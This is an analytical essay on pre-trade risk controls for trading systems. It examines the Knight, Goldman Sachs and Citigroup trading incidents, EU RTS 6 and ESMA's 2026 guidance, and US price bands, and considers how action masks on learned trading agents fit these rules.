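Knight could have found the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, orders meant for pre-market trading triggered automatic internal e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of them before trading began at 9:30, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the incident by including the messages in its monitoring. A gateway's log of refused orders could be just as useful for finding a faulty trading agent, but only if someone reads it or a program raises an alarm.

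Once trading began, Knight's technology staff searched for the problem while the router stayed connected to the market. They had no procedures for deciding when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse because incoming orders still carried the reused flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

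If a learned policy misbehaves, a firm might return to an earlier version, as is common after a bad update. The earlier version may not be safe if other systems have changed since it last ran. For example, if the earlier policy measured orders in hundreds of shares and the current one uses single shares, a router set up for the current policy would misread the earlier policy's orders. Staff would need to test the earlier policy with the current router before relying on it, or disconnect the agent while they investigated.

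Knight also broke rules on short selling during the router's failure. Many of the router's orders were short sales, but Knight did not mark them as such or make sure that it could borrow the shares.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including the automatic link between its capital thresholds and its orders. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

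### Goldman's one-dollar orders

Goldman's fault was in a system for trading options with its customers. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that a matching engine compared customers' orders with "axes", which were Goldman's own indications of interest in trading an option, subject to conditions such as price and size. An axe was supposed to stay inside the engine until it matched a customer's order. Goldman would then send the pair to an exchange.

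Goldman was moving some client services from an affiliated broker-dealer into its main one, according to the National Law Review's *Bridging the Week* (2015). The employee who configured the software did not fully understand how orders would flow through the new system, and nobody adequately reviewed the work. Goldman switched to the system on August 19, 2013, without telling the unit that monitored options trading, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015).

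The next morning, the configuration error turned axes into live orders, all priced at $1, for options on stocks and exchange-traded funds whose ticker symbols began with I, J or K. Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

The National Law Review describes Goldman's orders as sell orders. A sell order with a $1 limit can trade at any price of $1 or more, so Goldman's possible loss depends on what the option is worth. If an option is worth $5 a share and Goldman sells it for $1, Goldman loses $4 a share, or $400 on a contract covering 100 shares. If the option is worth 50 cents a share, few traders would pay $1 for it, so the order will probably do no harm.

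Goldman had two kinds of check that might have stopped the orders. One compared each order's price with a permitted range, but the range for pre-market trading was very wide. The SEC (2015) found that ranges similar to those Goldman used during regular hours would have caught thousands of the $1 orders.

The other check was a set of circuit breakers that stopped outgoing options messages when Goldman sent them too quickly. This kind of check can catch a fault that nobody foresaw, because it responds to the rate of messages regardless of what is wrong with the orders. The circuit breakers triggered, but an employee in Goldman's monitoring unit, Mission Control, lifted several of the blocks. According to SEC Actions, staff lifted blocks repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterward.

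Goldman stopped creating the orders before the open and began cancelling those already sent, but it did not cancel all of them in time. About 1.5 million contracts, representing 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the open. The exchanges later cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on clearly erroneous trades. Goldman lost about $38 million and could have lost $500 million without this relief. It also paid a $7 million penalty.

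The exchanges' rules therefore spared Goldman more than nine-tenths of the possible loss. A firm cannot count on the same relief for every mistake, because the rules cover only clearly erroneous trades. If an agent bought too many shares at ordinary market prices, those trades might not qualify.

The SEC also found a fault in Goldman's capital threshold, unrelated to the $1 orders. Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and left out several business units for months. Much like Knight with its disconnected limit, it had no automatic way to stop orders once it passed the threshold. In an incident as long as Knight's 45 minutes, Goldman would have made the calculation only once or twice, and someone would still have had to stop the orders by hand.

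### Who may release a blocked order

*Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (The Star, 2015) reports that the employee who lifted the blocks believed he had the authority, and that no one objected. ThinkAdvisor reports that he had not obtained authorization from the options traders. The SEC found that the employees responsible for the circuit breakers did not fully understand Goldman's policies on them, and that Goldman had not distributed those policies properly.

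The Market Access Rule's requirement of direct and exclusive control could not prevent this mistake because the employee worked for the broker, not a customer. The broker has to decide which of its staff may lift a block and what they must check first.

The National Law Review criticized the settlement, suggesting that Goldman could have argued in court that its policies were reasonable and that a few employees had failed to follow them. It also warned that regulators may judge a policy unreasonable only because it failed to anticipate every breakdown. This concern is fair, since the rule requires reasonable design, not perfection. But besides the employees' failures, the SEC found that the pre-market price ranges were too wide and that Goldman's written procedures for software changes lacked several precautions that would probably have prevented the incident.

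If staff lift a block repeatedly, the limit can end up only delaying orders. For example, if a circuit breaker stops trading after 1,000 orders and the count restarts each time someone lifts it, 15 releases would let 16,000 orders through. (The SEC's announcement does not give Goldman's threshold.) A firm could require a second person to approve the release if the same block triggers again within an hour. It could also let staff release only the orders they have examined and keep the block on the rest.

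The person deciding whether to release an order also needs to know what the desk was trying to do. A high rate of messages could come from a busy market or a fault, and Mission Control did not know that Goldman had changed the system the day before. Asking the options traders whether they meant to send thousands of orders at $1 would probably have shown which it was.

With a learned agent, the traders might find that question harder to answer, because nobody wrote the rule that produced the order. They could still compare the blocked orders with the agent's task, position and usual trading. If an agent had to sell 5,000 shares and the gateway had blocked orders to sell 300,000, they could keep the block in place without understanding the agent's neural network.

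If an agent often sends orders that the gateway harmlessly refuses, staff may also come to treat the gateway's alarms as routine and lift a block that should stay in place. A mask could help by preventing the predictable refusals, so the remaining ones would be more likely to indicate a real problem. Neither firm's system used a mask, so neither case tested this.

### What an action mask would have changed

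Both firms' systems followed instructions that people had written, and their faults arose when staff changed, installed or configured the software. A learned agent also relies on servers, routers and position records, and on people who can lift its limits, so the cases are useful evidence about the systems around a policy. They don't show how a trained policy would behave after a similar fault. They also can't show how often limits fail, because the SEC brought them only after something had gone wrong.

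A learned policy could have made Knight's error better or worse. Power Peg sent orders without regard to completed trades, whereas a policy that observed its growing position might have begun to reverse it. But a policy that had learned to buy when prices rise could have bought more as its own orders pushed prices up.

An action mask with a correct count of completed trades would have prevented Knight's surplus orders by giving "send another child order" zero probability once the parent order was filled. Power Peg's original limit did essentially the same thing. A mask would have failed in the same way if its count of filled shares had stayed at zero, because it would always have permitted another order.

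A developer could make the mask forbid all new orders when the count is missing. This would not help if the count were stuck at zero, because zero is a valid count for a new parent order. The software would also need to detect when trades occur but the count doesn't change.

If Knight had installed the mask as part of the update, the mask would also have been missing from the eighth server, which the technician missed. A partial update can also make a mask forbid the wrong action. If an agent's actions are "buy, hold, sell", the mask 0, 1, 1 forbids buying. If a new version reorders the actions as "sell, hold, buy" but one server still produces masks in the old order, the same mask forbids selling and lets the agent keep buying. Knight's reused flag similarly had one meaning on seven servers and another on the eighth.

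A mask could not have enforced the $2 million limit on the 33 Account either, unless its developers had given it the account's position and the value of the waiting orders. Knight's staff had not connected those figures to any automatic control, and they could have left them out of a mask too.

A mask would not have stopped Goldman's error. Suppose a learned agent had chosen to offer an option at $5 only if a customer wanted it. The mask would correctly have allowed that choice, and the router would then have turned it into an unconditional order at $1. Only a check after the router could have caught the change. A mask on whatever program produced Knight's 212 parent orders would also have made no difference, because those orders were legitimate when they reached the router.

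A mask that blocked prices far below the option's value could have helped if the agent itself had chosen to sell at $1. It would have kept blocking those orders after Mission Control lifted the circuit breakers, but only if the employee who lifted the breakers could not also switch off the mask.

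## Citigroup's mistaken sale of 2022 and the European guidance of 2026

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered a sale of $444 billion. The instruction itself was wrong, whereas at Knight and Goldman Sachs software had turned legitimate instructions into bad orders. Automatic blocks, a gradual trading schedule and the trader's cancellation kept more than 99% of the $444 billion out of the market, but the $1.4 billion that traded was 24 times the intended sale.

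Two UK regulators fined the firm in May 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The firm settled both cases, so no court tested the findings.

### One number in the wrong box

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a client asked Citigroup that morning to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks stocks worldwide. A trader planned to offset part of the resulting exposure by selling a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the sale directly into the order management system.

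The system accepted the size of a basket either in dollars or in units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader then checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. The feed that supplied the price was down, so the system used −1 instead. The field displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to a trader expecting to see 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

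A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without scrolling down. One of the warnings was meant to flag any basket above $100 million, but it lacked the market data to calculate the total, so it showed only a message that the total could not be found. A last window showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

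Missing market data had therefore weakened two safeguards at once, a small common-cause failure. If the system had rejected any basket it could not value, it would have stopped the sale at that point.

### How the basket shrank

The orders the trader released went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's execution system, where an algorithm divided each one into child orders and scheduled them over the rest of the day in line with the stock's usual trading volume. The table shows the basket's progress from entry to sale, using the FCA's figures.

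| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Released by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

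CitiSmart rejected seven orders because data was missing or the market was closed for a holiday. Four of its controls then suspended 242 orders, mostly because the orders were generating messages too quickly. One of the four suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived, and it caught only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. Although a control of this kind acts only after the price has moved, the PRA concluded that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

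At 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, the trader opened a risk report, expecting it to show that the desk would gain from rising prices. It instead showed a quickly growing $800 million position in the opposite direction. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Both regulators write that the sale coincided with the fall, but neither states how much of the fall it caused. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling early. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

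None of the staff monitoring the orders had stopped them. The team that normally monitored the firm's own trading was on leave. The desk covering for it, which usually monitored clients' orders, did not act on 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. Its staff were calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

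### Why the remainder was so large

The hard blocks rejected any single order over $2 billion or 200 million shares. Orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. With 349 stocks, a cap of $2 billion on each allows a basket of almost $700 billion. Orders in the intended basket would have averaged about $166,000, and the cap was roughly 12,000 times that.

Blocking a large share of a mistaken order doesn't help much when the order is this big. If the controls had blocked 99% of the $444 billion, the remaining $4.4 billion would still have been more than 75 times what the trader meant to sell.

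A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled all 349 orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the sale, but the firm had never installed one in London. The FCA also found that a hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily volume would have stopped every order. In London, Citigroup applied that block only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms.

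Within two weeks, Citigroup added both blocks in London and cut the cap on each order to $250 million. Under that cap, 349 orders could still add up to $87 billion, so the protection against a mistyped basket comes mainly from the limit on the basket's total value. A $4 billion limit on the total is 69 times the sale intended that day. A tighter limit would catch smaller mistakes but interfere with more of the desk's legitimate large baskets.

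The hard blocks also distorted the basket, which was supposed to copy an index. They removed the orders that were largest by value or number of shares, so the remaining orders no longer matched the index and would have been a poor hedge even at the right size. When several orders belong together, it may be safer to refuse them all if one is blocked.

A mask on a learned agent that trades baskets could have the same gap as Citigroup's per-order cap. If the agent chooses a quantity for each of 349 stocks and the mask checks each quantity separately, every quantity can be within its limit while the total is enormous, so the developer also has to limit the total. A mask that only keeps the agent within its task would not have caught Citigroup's error, because the task itself would have been to sell $444 billion.

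### A refused order in 2018 and a missing check in 2021

The PRA also investigated smaller accidents at the firm, and two of them involve the relation between inner and outer limits.

In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price, to move a client's position from another bank. The exchange refused both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff saw only that the exchange had refused the purchase. They split the purchase into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares and sent the first without a price limit. The second missed the closing auction, and nobody sent the sale again. The unmatched purchase pushed the price up, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

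The exchange's limit had worked as designed, but people's reaction to the refusal caused the loss. Citigroup later programmed CitiSmart to check orders against each exchange's size limit and keep them within it. A developer who copies an exchange's limit into a mask does much the same thing.

The second accident began in January 2021, when Citigroup switched off a control in its order router because CitiSmart already performed the same check before orders reached the router. Because of a software bug, the change also disabled three other controls in the router, on duplicate orders, volumes and prices, and nobody noticed for four months.

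Then, in May, a client sent an order for one stock, and the router began to generate about 600 child orders a second. It had produced 1,066,493 of them by the time staff cancelled the parent order. Citigroup's monitoring raised no alarm because the alarm depended on the disabled control, and the exchange noticed the problem first.

This case supports keeping an outer check even when an inner one covers the same rule. The support is somewhat indirect, because the harm came from losing the controls that the bug disabled, not the one that Citigroup meant to remove. But the bug took effect only because someone had judged a check to be redundant.

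### What RTS 6 requires

In the European Union, trading firms must follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and it is binding. It requires these controls on orders before they reach a trading venue:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside set price limits. They have to check both single orders and prices over a period of time.
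- Maximum order values and maximum order volumes keep unusually large orders out of the order book.
- Message limits prevent a firm from sending too many new orders, changes and cancellations.
- Execution throttles count how often a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch off until a designated employee switches it on again.

RTS 6 lets each firm set its own limits. A $2 billion cap on each order counts as a maximum order value, so a firm can have every kind of control that RTS 6 lists and still be badly protected.

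As soon as a firm sends an order, it must count the order toward its limits. It must also block orders that could breach its own risk thresholds. Where appropriate, it must apply such controls to the exposure of a client, a trader, a desk or the whole firm. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must limit the number of instruments the algorithm may trade, the number of venues the algorithm may use, the prices, values and number of its orders, and its positions.

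The regulation doesn't deal clearly with an agent that keeps sending orders that are refused. The message limit applies to messages sent to an order book, and an order that the firm's own gateway refuses never reaches the book. The throttle might stop the agent, depending on what counts as a repetition. The European Commission first refers to the number of times a strategy "has been applied", which could include failed attempts, and then to "repeated executions", which suggests completed trades.

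A firm may still override its controls to submit a blocked order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorize it. Under this procedure, Goldman's employee could not have released blocked orders on his own judgment.

The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, part of a companion regulation, also requires venues to run their own price collars and caps on order value and volume. European law therefore requires checks at both the firm and the venue, while the US Market Access Rule requires only one set of checks for each order.

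### Hard and soft blocks in the 2026 briefing

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, worked with them in 2024 to review firms' pre-trade controls because of what it calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics. ESMA does not name Citigroup, but the firm's mistaken orders traded in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, so ESMA almost certainly means the same event. The review found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that their practices differed and were not always robust.

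ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published on February 26, sets out what supervisors should expect. It is not binding, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why. It may still have considerable influence, because ESMA encourages national regulators to use it in inspections. The Central Bank of Ireland passed it on to firms in April, in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

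ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory under RTS 6 and also strongly recommends soft blocks. It does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders also must not be able to change a hard block's settings or get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The firm's risk and compliance staff must take part in any change.

One of Citigroup's controls would have failed this test. In the 14 months to February 2021, its equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a size limit in the firm's price-quoting system without the required approval. Thirty-one raised the limit. According to the PRA, the traders didn't know they needed approval.

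If a gateway refuses large orders and training rewards a learned agent for selling a large holding, the agent may well learn to slice the sale into many small orders without anyone intending it. ESMA's text concerns traders who slice orders deliberately, and it is unclear how a supervisor would treat an algorithm that had learned to do so. A limit on the combined size of the orders would make this question less important.

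ESMA adds that firms should, where possible, have hard-block settings "hard coded within an algorithm", so that it cannot produce an order above the limit. This is the closest the briefing comes to recommending an action mask, but it does not use the term, and its wording would also fit a simple check in the code after the policy has chosen an action.

Hard coding makes casual changes difficult, which would have helped with the 985 changes, but it also slows justified ones. ESMA itself considers it good practice for firms to measure the effect of their orders on the market during the day and adjust their controls accordingly. A firm could do both by fixing an upper bound in the code and letting risk staff set a lower limit. If the bound were 20,000 shares, staff could reduce the limit to 5,000 on a quiet holiday and restore it afterward, but they could not raise it above 20,000 without new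 code.

For soft blocks, ESMA recommends lower thresholds and a warning that requires some action from the trader, such as entering the order's details again. Whether this would have stopped the Citigroup sale depends on which details the trader had to enter. The trader might have noticed the $444 billion total if asked to type it, but would probably have entered 58 million again if asked only for the quantity.

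Warnings lose their effect if they appear too often. After a minor accident in November 2020, another trader on the same desk told Citigroup that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year had found that managers did not monitor how traders overrode soft blocks on some equity desks. ESMA wants monitoring staff to see soft blocks and to get an alert when several trigger at once. The 646 soft warnings in Citigroup's window would surely have triggered such an alert.

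Soft blocks work differently when a program enters the order, because it can re-enter the details perfectly without considering whether they make sense. For a learned agent, the firm would have to send the warning to a person and hold the order until that person answered, or replace the soft block with a hard one.

### Parent orders and child orders

When an algorithm slices a parent order into child orders, ESMA expects firms to apply value or volume limits to both the parent and each child. It also expects them to check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop.

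For a parent order of Q shares, of which F have traded and W are waiting in the market, the next child order should be no larger than

Q − F − W.

If the parent order is for 10,000 shares, 6,000 have traded and 3,000 are waiting, the next order can be for at most 1,000. When the algorithm cancels a waiting order, W, the number of shares waiting, falls and those shares become available again. A simpler check that added up every order sent would soon stop an agent that often cancels and replaces its orders, even if it had sold very little.

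This rule would have stopped Knight's router but not Citigroup's algorithm. The $1.4 billion sold was less than 1% of the $189 billion in parent orders, so the child orders were well within the limits set by their parent orders. The error was in the parent orders themselves, and only a limit on those orders could have caught it.

Even a limit on each parent order might not have stopped the basket, because each stock had its own parent order. The FCA considered a hard block on the basket's total the primary control against this kind of mistake, but ESMA's briefing does not mention baskets. RTS 6 may fill this gap by requiring controls on the exposure of a desk or the whole firm. Still, a firm could fully follow the briefing's section on parent and child orders and lack the hard block that Citigroup was missing in London.

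When a learned agent executes a large order, that order is the parent and each order the agent chooses is a child. The action space of Cheridito and Weiss's agent already enforces the rule. A separate program could calculate the same limit from the exchange's trade reports and so catch an error in the agent's own record.

### Clients with direct electronic access

A firm that is not a member of an exchange can send orders under a member's trading code, an arrangement European law calls direct electronic access. The member must pass all the client's orders through pre-trade controls that are separate from the client's own. It may buy these controls or use the venue's, but only the member may set or change the limits. This rule closely resembles the US requirement of direct and exclusive control.

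ESMA states that a client's controls never relieve the member of its duty. The limits must reflect the credit and risk limits the member has assigned to each client, so a single generous setting for every client would not comply.

The European rules also require the member to examine a client's strategies, pre-trade controls and monitoring before granting access, and to reassess its clients' systems every year. If the client uses trading software from another company, the member must make sure the software has controls equivalent to those in RTS 6. A client that is itself a regulated investment firm and trades by algorithm must run its own pre-trade controls, so the law then requires checks at the client, the member and the venue.

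ESMA similarly says that firms that trade directly should not rely solely on trading venues' limits, such as the €20 million cap that stopped Citigroup's orders in 2018.

### Learned algorithms under the guidance

ESMA mentions reinforcement learning only once, in a list with deep learning, neural networks and generative AI. It says these technologies produce trading signals that conventional algorithms then act on, often with no person involved. It also says firms should consider the risks of such signals when they design pre-trade controls. An agent whose policy chooses the orders itself doesn't quite fit this description, although nothing suggests that ESMA meant to exclude it.

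The briefing contains no special test for learned policies, but it has a general expectation that firms calibrate their controls for the full range of signals their systems are designed to act on. This is demanding for a neural network, because a developer can't assume that the network's behavior in testing covered that range. If the action space allows an order for 5,000,000 shares, the safe assumption is that the network may one day output it.

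ESMA's guidance lists the retraining of machine-learning components among the changes after which firms should consider testing an algorithm again. Firms must record and approve every material change. They should also watch for small recalibrations that together amount to a material change. Suppose an agent is retrained every week and its average order grows by 2% each time. No single week's change looks unusual, but after a year the average order is 2.8 times as large. The firm would notice this growth if it compared each new version with the last fully tested one, as well as with the previous week's. A frozen policy avoids this problem until someone replaces it.

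Firms have to test pre-trade controls before using them, and again after any major change to an algorithm in which the controls are embedded. It is unclear whether retraining the network counts as such a change if the mask's code stays the same. Testing again seems wise, since the retrained network may take different inputs or list its actions in a different order.

ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the figures when they review their limits. A gateway can easily count the orders it refuses, but one agent stuck at its cap could produce thousands of refusals from a single cause. Firms would learn more if they counted first refusals and repeats separately. A mask produces no refusals, so the firm would have to log the choices it ruled out. Without that log, a count of zero could mean that the agent's own choices stay within the limit, that the mask is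 working or that the mask is missing.

Under RTS 6, the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. ESMA explains that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge them. By the same reasoning, the team that trained an agent could hardly monitor it independently. Firms should also have written procedures for handling repeated triggers of the same block. These would cover an agent that keeps sending a refused order.

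### Could a limit in the code be enough?

When a client has direct electronic access, the exchange member must run its own checks. The texts are less clear about a firm that trades its own money as a member of an exchange.

RTS 6 requires such a firm to carry out controls "on order entry" but doesn't specify which program must run them. ESMA accepts that market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell, may build the controls into the code that generates their quotes. It also prefers hard-coded limits. A mask or a hard-coded check could therefore plausibly serve as one of the required controls, and the case for this is stronger than under the US rule.

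As under the US rule, a penalty in training could not satisfy the regulation, and one could object that a mask does not either, because it leaves no forbidden orders to block. ESMA evidently prefers that such orders never arise, but its briefing cannot change the regulation's wording.

A mask can't meet all of the firm's duties. In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel orders already waiting in the market, and a mask can't do this because it acts before the agent sends an order. As in the US, some limits have to cover more than one agent. The firm also needs independent people to monitor the trading, whatever its code does.

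The texts are least clear about whether a firm needs a second, separate check on the same limit. They require the member's checks to be separate from a client's, but do not require a firm's checks on its own algorithms to be separate from those algorithms. ESMA lets a firm leave out one type of control if others already achieve its purpose and the firm justifies the omission in its annual self-assessment. A firm might therefore argue that a mask on order size makes a size limit in its gateway unnecessary.

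Citigroup reasoned in a similar way when it switched off the router's check in 2021. The PRA criticized the firm because the change disabled other controls and nobody noticed for months. It did not state that removing a duplicate check was itself a breach. It also faulted Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. A firm that relied on a mask alone would have to test it together with the position record, the policy and the router, because a fault in any of them could cause an order to be sent that the mask appeared to have ruled out.

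## Exchange price bands and the failure of June 2024

An order that passes the firm's and the broker's checks must still pass the trading venue's. For US shares, these include a collar on the price of each order, a price range outside which nobody may trade, and a pause when trading gets stuck at the edge of that range. On June 3, 2024, the published range was wrong for dozens of stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares fell from about $622,000 to about $185 in seconds.

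### A collar, a band and a pause

A price collar checks a single order when it arrives. Nasdaq plans one for its new night session, which will accept only orders with a stated price, according to Mondaq's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026). PolicyRisk's summary of the rules says Nasdaq will reject an order priced more than 10% or $0.50, whichever is greater, away from a reference price. With a reference price of $100, it would reject a bid above $110, and with a reference price of $3, a bid above $3.50.

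The next check, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), covers all trading in a stock. The US stock exchanges and FINRA drew up the plan after the flash crash of May 6, 2010. It sets a lower and an upper price band for each stock during regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and every venue must have procedures reasonably designed to prevent trades outside the bands. The plan does not cover options, so it does not protect against an error like Goldman's.

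The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the formula. If R is the reference price and p is a percentage, the bands are

R ± p·R.

The reference price, R, is normally the average price of eligible trades over the past five minutes. It stays in place for at least 30 seconds, and then changes only if the new average differs from it by at least 1%. The day's first reference price is the opening price on the exchange that lists the stock, or the previous close if the stock opens without a trade.

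The percentage depends on the previous day's closing price and on the stock's tier. Tier 1 contains stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 and some exchange-traded products, and Tier 2 contains nearly all others.

| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Doubled in the last 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% | Tier 1 only |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% | Both tiers |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | Both tiers |

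For a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $100, the bands are $95 and $105 for most of the day and $90 and $110 in the last 25 minutes. For a Tier 2 share, they are $90 and $110 all day. The bands also used to double in the first 15 minutes, until the SEC (2019) approved an amendment that ended this and made the plan permanent.

The Tier 1 bands stay where they are if the five-minute average rises from $100 to $100.80, but move to $96.14 and $106.26 if it rises to $101.20. The bands restrain sudden moves but allow the price to go much further over several minutes. The average gives every trade equal weight, whatever its size, so ten purchases of 100 shares affect it ten times as much as one purchase of 1,000. An agent that splits its orders into small trades could therefore move the bands by its own trading.

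A stock enters a limit state when the best bid in the market equals the upper band or the best offer equals the lower band. If nobody trades with that quote or cancels it within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses everywhere for five minutes. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day.

### A buy order above the upper band

A venue can keep an order from trading above the band by rejecting or repricing it. Suppose the upper band is $105 and an agent bids $107 for 1,000 shares. Sellers are offering 400 shares at $104.90 and more at $106. The order would pass a 10% collar, which allows bids up to $110, but the agent cannot buy at $106, which is above the band.

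If the venue rejects the order, the agent buys nothing, even though 400 shares were available at a permitted price. If the venue reprices the order to $105, the agent buys the 400 shares and its bid for the other 600 stays at $105. That bid equals the upper band, so it starts the 15-second clock. Trading in the stock will then halt for everyone unless someone sells to the agent or the agent cancels in time.

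Repricing turns bids of $106, $107 and $109 all into bids of $105, so it causes aliasing, as a projection does. After a rejection, a frozen policy can send the same bid again. During the day this may soon end, because the reference price catches up with the market or the stock pauses.

The repeats could last much longer at night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) creates bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., with a planned start on December 6, 2026. The bands use two reference prices, the official close and the last sale of a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $100 and that last sale is at $110, its bands are $80 and $132 all night.

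These bands don't move, and trading doesn't pause automatically when the price reaches one. An agent that wants to pay $135 could therefore be refused until 4 a.m. The listing exchange may halt the stock for the rest of the night if traders consistently place orders outside the bands, so an agent's repeatedly refused orders might help cause a halt.

### Limits that the exchange sets and limits that it only runs

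CME Group, which operates several US futures exchanges, uses a collar called price banding, which rejects bids too far above a reference price and offers too far below it. CME sets the permitted distance for each product. The check protects the market's prices and does not depend on the trader's other holdings.

CME also applies limits to individual accounts, but lets firms choose the values. CME Group's *Pre-Trade Risk Management* describes caps on position size, measured in contracts, and on money at risk, measured in margin or contract value. Risk administrators at the trading firm, or at the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, can set these caps, block an account's new orders and cancel those already waiting. CME's software records every change to the settings.

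A trading firm may also have its own price bands, but these can be ineffective if set at the wrong level. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2024) concerns a trader whose automated system had large bids in the market for two-year Treasury futures in 2021. Another participant sold into those bids so aggressively that Velocity Logic, CME's control on fast price moves, briefly halted the market. When trading resumed, the trader's system sold thousands of contracts at successive prices to hedge its position. The system had a price band for sales, but the trader had set it at a useless level. In the case against the firm, CME Group's disciplinary panel found that these sales caused a price spike.

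The exchange's halt worked, but it could only delay the system's reaction. A band set at a sensible price might have stopped the sales after the first few price levels.

### Fair prices and excessive positions

Price checks miss errors unrelated to price. Suppose a firm allows its agent to hold up to 50,000 shares, but the agent's position record is stuck at zero. The agent buys 10,000 shares ten times at about the market price of $100. All ten orders are well inside the collar and the bands, and the agent ends up with 100,000 shares.

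An account limit of 50,000 shares at the exchange would have blocked the sixth order. But if the agent had bought 20,000 shares on each of five exchanges, the same limit at each would not have blocked any of the orders. This is another reason for FINRA's warning that brokers should not leave their financial thresholds to exchanges.

### June 3, 2024

Two securities information processors calculate the LULD bands during the day, and every trading venue enforces them. The processors also combine the quotes and trades of all US exchanges into common data feeds. The processor for stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) operates under the Consolidated Tape Association (CTA). If this processor publishes a wrong band, every exchange that trades the stock receives the same error.

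The Stack (2024) quotes CTA as saying that it had a problem with the bands between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m., which "may have been related to a new software release". CTA switched to its backup data center, where the previous version was still running. Returning to old software had made Knight's failure worse, but here it solved the main problem. As a side effect of the switch, a software defect appeared at another exchange, IEX, according to Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* (2024).

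NYSE told Global Trading that the faulty bands triggered halts in up to 40 stocks, which resumed trading shortly before noon. The Lewiston Tribune (2024) reported that CTA's list included Chipotle, Bank of Montreal and Berkshire's class A shares, but not its class B shares. FTF News quotes an update with a count of 49 stocks. Both numbers may include correct halts. According to an NYSE notice reprinted by Markets Media (2024), the exchange was still sorting the erroneous halts from the others.

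Neither statement explains how a wrong band could lead to a trade at $185. Joe Saluzzi, a partner at the brokerage Themis Trading, at first objected that a wrong band alone could not explain the trade, since a sell order should have traded against all the higher bids first. He later told Global Trading that, as he understood it, brokers' systems had cancelled customers' orders when the wrong bands arrived, which emptied the order books.

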